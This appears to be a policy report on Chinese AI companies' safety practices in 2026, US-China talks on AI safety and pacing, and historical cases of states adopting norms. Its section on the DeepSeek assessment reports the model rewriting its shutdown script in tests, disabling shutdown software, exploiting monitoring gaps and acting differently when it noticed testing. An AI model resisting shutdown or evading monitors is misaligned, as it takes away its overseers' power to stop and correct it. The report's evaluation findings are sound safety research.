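Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and more recent estimates are similar. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months earlier. In late November Ahmed reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Nearly every AI researcher Lawfare's writers spoke to in China complained of having too little computing power, so the gap may not close soon.

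The gap between Chinese and American models is already much smaller in some skills. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares it with American models. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity benchmark. Companies choose which benchmarks to advertise, but hacking is one of the skills that worry governments most, so a small gap in hacking matters more for safety than the average gap across skills.

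All these comparisons use released models. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*), so the gap may be larger when unreleased models are counted.

### Promises, from Seoul to the 2026 framework

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to hold back a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, and it missed the deadline.

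In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, pledged through a Chinese industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about what the models can and can't do. The pledge set no level of risk at which a company would have to stop. DeepSeek released R1 the next month without any safety test results, and published some only when its paper on the model appeared in *Nature* that September.

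The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, appeared in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call it "a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance" in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. The association is a network of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University, and can't order a company to submit a model for testing.

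TC260, a national standards committee, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025 and 2026. The second version refined the list of risks and explored ways to grade them, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Thorbecke writes that the third, from September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The 2024 version already included a warning that AI might one day try to seize control from humans, so the addition is probably a change of emphasis.

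President Xi Jinping had mentioned loss of control of AI in a speech that July, apparently for the first time in public. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists, cautions that it isn't clear whether Chinese leaders share the international safety community's concern about AI systems whose goals differ from ours.

The framework is a technical document, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law. A 2025 revision of China's cybersecurity law mentioned AI but created no new duties for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. Officials have since announced plans for legislation on the full life cycle of AI. Three groups of legal scholars had published their own proposals by April 2026, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The latest, from Nanjing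 University, is a short "basic law" of general principles that would leave the detail to regulators.

### Counting what companies disclose

China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports findings by the American research firm SemiAnalysis on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Thirty-one had a published safety result for that specific model, but only nine had one at or before launch, when it could still help a customer decide whether to use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the model itself.

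These figures probably make the companies look worse than their record on their most important models would. Developers often release many versions of a model, and the count treats a small one the same as the flagship. A company that published a thorough report on its flagship and nothing on 24 smaller versions would score 4 percent. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published such tests, and it includes no American companies for comparison.

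Chinese AI companies may have done a lot of testing that they didn't make public. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess the chatbots' security and register them with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. A 2024 standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Companies have to run these tests but don't have to publish the results.

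Outside bodies test Chinese models too. In July 2025 CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most results are anonymous. A developer that learns privately that its model failed can still fix it, but customers won't know to avoid the model in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer acted.

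### What changed between August and December 2026

Zhipu acted first. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, didn't stop the model from helping to develop cyberattacks. They also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.3 was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Zhipu held back its weights for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, before releasing them in stages. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, which could help maintainers fix flaws before attackers found them. But Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

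Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skill itself. In October it said it had removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company didn't want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so filtering the data slowed the growth of hacking skill but didn't reverse it.

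Removing data from an open-weight model's training set should protect against misuse for longer than training the model to refuse, because users would have to teach it a skill it never learned. But that may not be very hard. Zhipu made GLM-5.3 better at coding and autonomous tasks just by training GLM-5.2 further, so a well-equipped attacker could probably restore some of what Moonshot left out.

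Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November. Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights within days, along with system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The 81-page card included outside evaluations of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training.

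Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up a safety department.

### The DeepSeek assessment

The most detailed results are for DeepSeek V4 Pro, in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but the two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek couldn't review, change or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, both with and without guardrails (additional protections around the model). It compared the results with those of DeepSeek's previous version, two other Chinese models and one OpenAI model.

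In all five areas, DeepSeek's model was less capable of harm than the best open and closed models. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biological tests, and it might help users with laboratory problems that would otherwise require expert knowledge. Its attempts to manipulate people were easier to detect than the previous version's. It was also more reluctant than that version to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly less reluctant than the other models.

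The DeepSeek model's safeguards were fairly weak against determined users. When testers adapted their attacks to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points and helped most with biological risks. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's guardrails, so the figures without them matter more for an open release.

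The shutdown figures are uncertain because the model often recognised that it was being tested and may have behaved differently as a result. Concordia also tested the model only by prompting it, so the results don't show how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it, which is one of the main risks of open weights.

DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy on 3 December, a week after the assessment. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approval before people can download a model, even if DeepSeek has already approved it for its own website. To decide whether to allow downloads, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model then available and with the leading closed ones.

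This company rule is close to the catching-up view, since DeepSeek will examine a model more strictly as it nears the frontier. The rule makes sense if an attacker gains little from a model when a stronger one is already free to download. But each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill, and developers take turns releasing models that are each two points better than the last. After ten releases the best open model scores 80, although each company took only a small step. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes block a model that added very little danger.

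### Have Chinese models become safer?

Concordia also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading Chinese and foreign models. In May 2026 AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to a new version in July, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests.

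The May and August findings are compatible, because a model can become more dangerous even as its safeguards improve. For example, a model that could help with ten kinds of serious attack and refuses half of them will help with five. If the next version could help with forty and refuses three quarters of them, it will help with ten.

Test results for DeepSeek's models are similarly mixed. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in the latest model than in earlier versions, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to loss of control. These tests took place before or during the autumn changes, so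 it is too early to say how much the changes have helped.

### Why did companies act when they did?

The catching-up view explains some of the timing, but the absolute ability of the Chinese companies' models explains it better than their position in the race does. Zhipu attributed the delay to its model's new hacking skill. Zhipu and Moonshot, whose models were nearly tied as the best open ones, also acted before Tencent and DeepSeek, as the view predicts for the strongest developers. But the Chinese companies weren't obviously gaining on the American ones at the time, and by Ahmed's account they may have been falling further behind.

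The view is less accurate about which practices came first. It predicts that developers will begin by protecting their investment, and Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed fits this prediction. But Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek continued to release their model weights openly, and began with measures that mainly protect other people.

Fear of cyberattack helps explain that choice, since anyone could turn an open Chinese model against Chinese companies. Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent all took precautions against hacking. These precautions also required fairly little sacrifice. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which most customers care about more than its ability to hack. In the earlier inequality, S > V, hacking skill has a low V for such a company.

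Chinese regulators were increasing the pressure as well. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led effort to build a safety benchmark, which began by July. The new governance framework followed in September, and the draft export controls in October. The export draft can't have caused Moonshot's data filtering, because Moonshot must have filtered the data before training, and it announced the finished model about a week after the draft appeared. Companies may have had some warning, though. Regulators had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls by July, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026).

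No Chinese rule required an 81-page system card or an outside test for loss of control. A company might still do both voluntarily, either to influence the planned law or to show that the law isn't needed.

European law may have mattered more for DeepSeek. The title of its policy refers to "systemic risk", the European Union's legal term for risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for these models lists four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Concordia's five areas cover almost the same risks. In 2026 the European AI Office selected Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what it should require of outside evaluators. DeepSeek was probably preparing for European rules, at least in part. This would support the view that states and companies act when refusing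 would hurt them, because developers that ignore those rules risk fines or losing European customers.

Chinese companies have also borrowed from American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic made system cards common, and American developers had held back or staged releases before Zhipu did. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie have begun to talk publicly about safety evaluation. A Chinese developer that wants foreign users to see it as a serious frontier company has some reason to publish similar documents. But Chinese companies could have copied American system cards since at least 2023, so imitation alone doesn't explain why they waited until 2026.

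Growing ability and fear of hacking were probably the main causes of the delay and the data filtering, while European rules and American examples had more influence on the published documents. This judgement is tentative because there are so few companies and so many changes happened in the same months.

### Comparing trailing American developers

Meta and xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division, help separate the effect of lagging from that of being Chinese. Both are American and have mostly trailed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety practices should resemble those of the American leaders if nationality matters most, but look more like those of Chinese companies if lagging does.

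The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside experts grade developers on their safety practices, favours the second explanation. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored clearly higher than the other companies. Meta and xAI received around a D, about the same as Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Nationality made some difference, but not always in the Americans' favour. The reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, and thought these rules held Chinese companies to a stronger minimum standard than Western companies on some measures. But Meta and xAI, which had signed the same Seoul commitments as Zhipu, both published a framework by February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft.

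Catching up doesn't necessarily make a company careful. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it matched or beat the best models in the world on several tests, but xAI didn't publish a safety report until the following month. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by people who worried about AI risk before either company led in anything, so their higher grades may come from their founders' beliefs as well as their position. No Chinese company leads in AI yet, so the comparison lacks the most useful case.

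The index also predates the Chinese disclosures of autumn 2026. Tencent or DeepSeek might well get a higher grade if those disclosures were counted.

### Safety as compliance

Sceptics think that Chinese developers treat safety mainly as a way to satisfy the authorities, and they have good evidence for the period before August 2026. The official test questions for chatbots cover 31 risks, and the first category is content that violates "core socialist values". A company can get very good at passing such a test while learning almost nothing about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

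Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says it was unclear whether DeepSeek had tested an earlier model, V3.2, for safety at all. The article says V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but warns that a developer that doesn't routinely test its models won't notice when a later one is dangerous, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

Chinese officials may also mean something different by safety. The state-led benchmark that Chen describes covers concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. But Thorbecke argues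 that the Communist Party has its own reason to worry about loss of control, because a machine nobody can control could threaten the Party too.

Moonshot's data filtering counts against the sceptics, because a company that cares only about compliance wouldn't usually give up some of its model's performance when no rule required it. DeepSeek's decision to pay for an assessment it couldn't veto also counts against them, and the assessment turned out to include embarrassing results about shutdown. But Concordia published it on 26 November, more than three months after the August date in the model's name. That was far too late to affect that model, though it could inform DeepSeek's next release.

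The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they do, in America as well as China. The best evidence that a developer takes safety seriously would be a decision to withhold a profitable model because it had failed a test. Zhipu came closest when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but those weights were a free download, and the delay gave anyone who wanted the model a reason to pay for Zhipu's own service.

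## Would Washington and Beijing accept common AI safety rules?

China can adopt the leading country's norm on AI safety only if that country has one. When China joined the Berne Convention in 1992, the treaty was more than a century old, and officials could read exactly what membership required. The Chinese companies that delayed releases or paid for outside tests in autumn 2026 had no treaty specifying what to test for, and they were mostly following rules they had written themselves.

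Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on global AI governance, mentions hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, most of them non-binding. In 2024 the United Nations looked at seven of the most important international initiatives and estimated that only the seven wealthy members of the G7 belonged to all of them, while about a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman thinks the main thing missing is "red lines", especially against AI that people couldn't control or contain.

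The focus of the international summits has changed too. After the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain, several countries set up safety institutes. In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed theirs, and that year's summit was about "AI Action". Many attendees thought it resembled a trade show.

### American rules in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments to pause that had applied regardless of what its competitors did. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A trailing state is unlikely to accept a restraint that a leading developer considers too burdensome to accept alone.

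On 29 September American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

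State laws are binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

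These laws mainly require disclosure, reporting and audits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November by proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

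Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

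By December 2026, the United States had the beginnings of a norm on disclosure but none on how fast developers may advance or how capable their systems may become. If Washington asked China to accept a limit on capability, Chinese negotiators could ask why the United States hadn't accepted one itself, just as Thai and South Korean officials asked in the 1980s why it hadn't joined the Berne Convention.

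### The dispute over pacing

The argument about slowing AI development became a diplomatic matter within a week. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) dates the argument's start to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

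Amodei argued that a slowdown might add "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Developers could use the time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

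The slowdown was meant to be worldwide, which would require Chinese cooperation. But The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War.

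China's foreign ministry used the word "fearmongering" in its response on 14 September. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes the ministry as dismissing the idea of a coordinated slowdown. But Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) connects the word to Amodei's warning about the dangers of Chinese AI. If that is right, Beijing was objecting to being treated as the threat, and its position on a slowdown is less certain.

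Gabriel Wagner, who writes for the newsletter AI Safety in China, told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. China's new governance framework, published the same month, covers the risk of self-improving AI, which was also one of Coxon's main worries.

President Trump also opposed restraints on AI. The News International reports that he called fears of extinction a "hoax", and Lee reports that he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Before Xi Jinping's state visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

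The visit took place from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese text, in which the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording, which is nearly identical except that it uses "super intelligence" for AI and says "by November".

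The dialogue had some precedent. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) lists an agreement to cooperate on "AI guardrails" among the few concrete results of Trump's May summit in China. AI Safety in China reported the launch of a dialogue the same month. The incident channel was a more specific step, but unlike New York's law for companies, the published sentence doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

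Neither side agreed to slow anything down. After the summit Trump said he still intended to outpace China.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account contains nothing else about AI and reports no joint commitment on it. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

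American officials described a larger result. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a broad version of that agreement, in which humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and a narrower one, in which AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

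The difference matters for drones, because a drone that picks its own target in a trench would break the broader rule but might not count as a major military action. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with what the United States was doing in Geneva that same week, which was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but the Chinese text doesn't mention weapons.

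Even the narrower version would go beyond what Xi had accepted before. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording would also cover large conventional attacks. Thorbecke nonetheless calls it "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries.

Thorbecke also writes that AI safety talks were supposed to take place on the sidelines in Shenzhen. The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

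Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. Keeping the two separate may protect the understanding from trade disputes, but it also means that Bessent wasn't offering Beijing looser chip controls in return for safety commitments.

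### Who would gain from a slowdown

A slowdown that treats both countries equally can still favour the leader. Suppose the best American models score 100 on some scale of capability, the best Chinese models score 93, and both gain a point a month. The Chinese developers are then seven months behind. If both countries agree to halve their speed, the gap stays at seven points, but the Chinese developers need fourteen months instead of seven to reach the current American level.

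Export controls could slow Chinese developers more than the agreement required. Amodei proposed combining a slowdown with these controls, so Beijing had reason to see the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent. China objected to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 on the same grounds. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told The Guardian that China, having spent years narrowing the gap, is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies design.

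A fixed ceiling on capability, by contrast, would eventually end the American lead. If neither country could go above 106, American developers would reach the limit in six months and Chinese developers would catch up in thirteen. OpenAI's proposed limits could have this effect while they were in force, although a developer could go beyond them by proving that its safeguards were adequate. China might therefore prefer a ceiling to a slower pace, while the United States might prefer the slower pace.

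The leader is more worried about slowing down while its rival carries on. If American developers stopped at 100 and Chinese developers didn't, China would catch up in seven months. It might take somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn by distilling American models and would have no new ones to use. Amodei hoped for a delay of one or two years, which the United States couldn't get alone because its lead is much shorter than that.

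*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that America should slow down but can't, because China would have to slow down too and won't. The weakest step is probably the claim that China won't, since nobody has offered China a slowdown without measures to preserve the American lead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. It isn't clear how a small advantage in the best model would turn into military domination, or how long such an advantage would last. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. If China would feel forced to race harder, a larger American lead could make a slowdown harder to negotiate.

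Whether the two governments could agree depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose a government values a joint slowdown at 3, a race between both at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If it values racing alone at 4, because it expects to win something worth having, it should race whatever the other side does. If it thinks even the winner may lose control of its AI, it might value racing alone at only 2. It should then slow down if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same.

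Inspections would help in the second case by giving each government evidence about the other's behaviour, but they would not persuade a government that would rather be the only one racing. Trump, who calls extinction fears a hoax and wants to outpace China, seems to have that preference. Xi's preferences are harder to judge.

### Control and speed in China

Lee argues that Americans mostly debate safety versus speed, while the Chinese debate control versus speed. "Control" here largely means the Communist Party's control over information, data and social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so foreigners can easily misread official statements. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

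The clearest example is a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter data management, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing AI development.

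Other parts of the government have targets for adopting AI quickly. Under its "AI+" programme, China wants adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local officials also gain from building data centres and showing that businesses use AI. Some Chinese researchers work on catastrophic risks, but Lee thinks they have much less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Public Chinese military doctrine also shows little support for restraint.

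These targets don't necessarily rule out a limit on the most advanced models. A factory in Guangdong can adopt a model that already exists, even if developers have agreed not to train a much stronger one. A government that cares mainly about adoption would lose less from such a limit than one that mainly wants the best model. But Chinese officials also want to close the gap with the United States, and they may doubt that current models are good enough for every job they have in mind.

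Concern in Beijing appears to be growing. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, though, and it doesn't call for a slowdown.

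Many people in China find AI safety warnings remote and distinctly Western, according to The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). The article suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. A government that believes it could do this has less reason to work on prevention.

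*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will act on AI safety only if they see it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. Chan's example is climate change, which China began to take seriously in the late 2000s. If Chan is right, Amodei's essay may have been counterproductive, because it presented safety as part of a plan to keep China behind.

### The rules both sides accept

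So far the two governments have accepted communication about AI incidents and, if Bessent's account is accurate, human involvement in major military action. They give up little by accepting either, so V is close to zero in the inequality S > V. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, for instance if an AI agent in one country broke into a power company in the other. Human involvement suits generals in both countries, who want to decide for themselves when a war begins.

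Limits on pace are different because V is high for both countries. Washington would give up part of its lead under a ceiling, and Beijing would give up its chance to catch up soon under an equal slowdown. This fits the view that leaders resist norms that restrain them, but a trailing state has resisted the same kind of norm for different reasons. Trump's refusal also reflects his belief that the danger is imaginary, so another president with the same technological lead might decide differently.

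The leading companies are harder to fit into that view, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for limits on themselves, although neither has offered to stop while others continue. The two companies may fear what they are building. They may also expect the limits to protect them, because a company that already has large safety teams can pass a demanding test more easily than its competitors.

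Safety tests and disclosure might be easier to agree on than limits on the pace of AI development, because both countries already have some rules on testing and disclosure. But China's mandatory chatbot tests mostly cover content, while the American state laws focus on catastrophic harm. The two governments would have to agree on what the tests are for before either could rely on the other's results.

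### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to write rules without waiting for Washington and Beijing. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

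Some of the most important American developers signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta didn't. Neither did the United States or China, the governments that could force the remaining developers to follow it. Even a signatory could decide that outside testing of a particular model wasn't appropriate without breaking its promise.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Trump had rejected global rules in Shenzhen only days earlier. Beijing may find a UN process easier to accept than an American plan. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, writes that China wants an equal seat when countries set AI standards. It would have one at the UN, though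 it could also use that seat to oppose independent oversight.

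## Which historical triggers could work for AI safety, and how quickly

The table sets out ten of the historical cases by the four dates. Some entries are rough, especially those for taking the lead.

| Case | Took the lead | Joined | Began to enforce | Began to champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, foreign copyright | By the 1930s | 1955 (Universal Copyright Convention), 1989 (Berne) | 1891, with conditions | By 1984 |
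| Japan, patents | 1980s, in electronics | 1899 | 1896, more strictly from 1975 | 1988 (business), 2005 (government) |
| Switzerland, patents | By the 1970s, in drugs | 1883 | 1907 (chemical processes), 1978 (chemical products) | Around 1990 |
| South Korea, patents and copyright | 1990s, in memory chips | 1980 (Paris) | From 1987, slowly | By 2011 |
| Chile, drug patents | Never | 1991 | Still in dispute | Never |
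| China, intellectual property | In some industries only | 1992 (Berne), 2001 (WTO) | Mainly from 2014 | Not clearly yet |
| China and India, CFCs | Never | 1991 and 1992 | 1990s, with foreign money | Never |
| China, nuclear non-proliferation | Never | 1992 | No clear date | No clear date |
| United States, biological weapons | By 1969 | 1972 | 1969 | From 1969 |
| United States, privateering | After 1898 | Never | 1898 | Never |

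In seven of the ten cases, the state joined the norm before it led or without ever leading. But the four states that championed patents or copyright abroad had all first led in at least one major industry. Leadership seems to matter much more for championing a norm than for joining it.

South Korea gave in to American pressure within eight months, but took more than two decades to satisfy Washington that it was enforcing the new laws. So pressure can secure a promise in about the time Chinese AI developers need to match today's American models, but enforcement may take far longer.

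AI rules might be easier to enforce than copyright. South Korean police had to deal with many small copyists, whereas a Chinese regulator could start with about ten companies. Similarly, Nixon's decision on biological weapons took effect quickly because the government owned the weapons and could destroy them.

### What set off the changes

Domestic producers helped bring about stricter rules in the United States and China, but only after they had grown for decades. China already has several AI developers with valuable models, so it may not have to wait that long again. But producers ask for rules that suit them. Geely wanted damages for stolen trade secrets, and a Chinese AI developer would probably want the same long before it wanted a requirement to publish failed tests.

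Laws changed fastest when governments were offered market access or something equally valuable in return. Japan gained jurisdiction over foreigners on its soil, South Korea kept its access to the American market, and China entered the WTO. Each government knew roughly what it would get. The United States has not made China a comparable offer on AI safety.

Companies may also seek a law when competitors undercut their voluntary restraint. American publishers relied on an informal rule, the "courtesy of the trade", until ten-cent reprints made it worthless, and then campaigned for a law. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have each accepted some delay, expense or loss of performance for the sake of safety. If a newcomer skipped such safety measures and took their users, the three companies would have a commercial reason to ask Beijing to make safety tests compulsory. The publishers needed over a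 decade to get their law, partly because printers resisted. Beijing could move faster, although local officials who want cheap AI might object.

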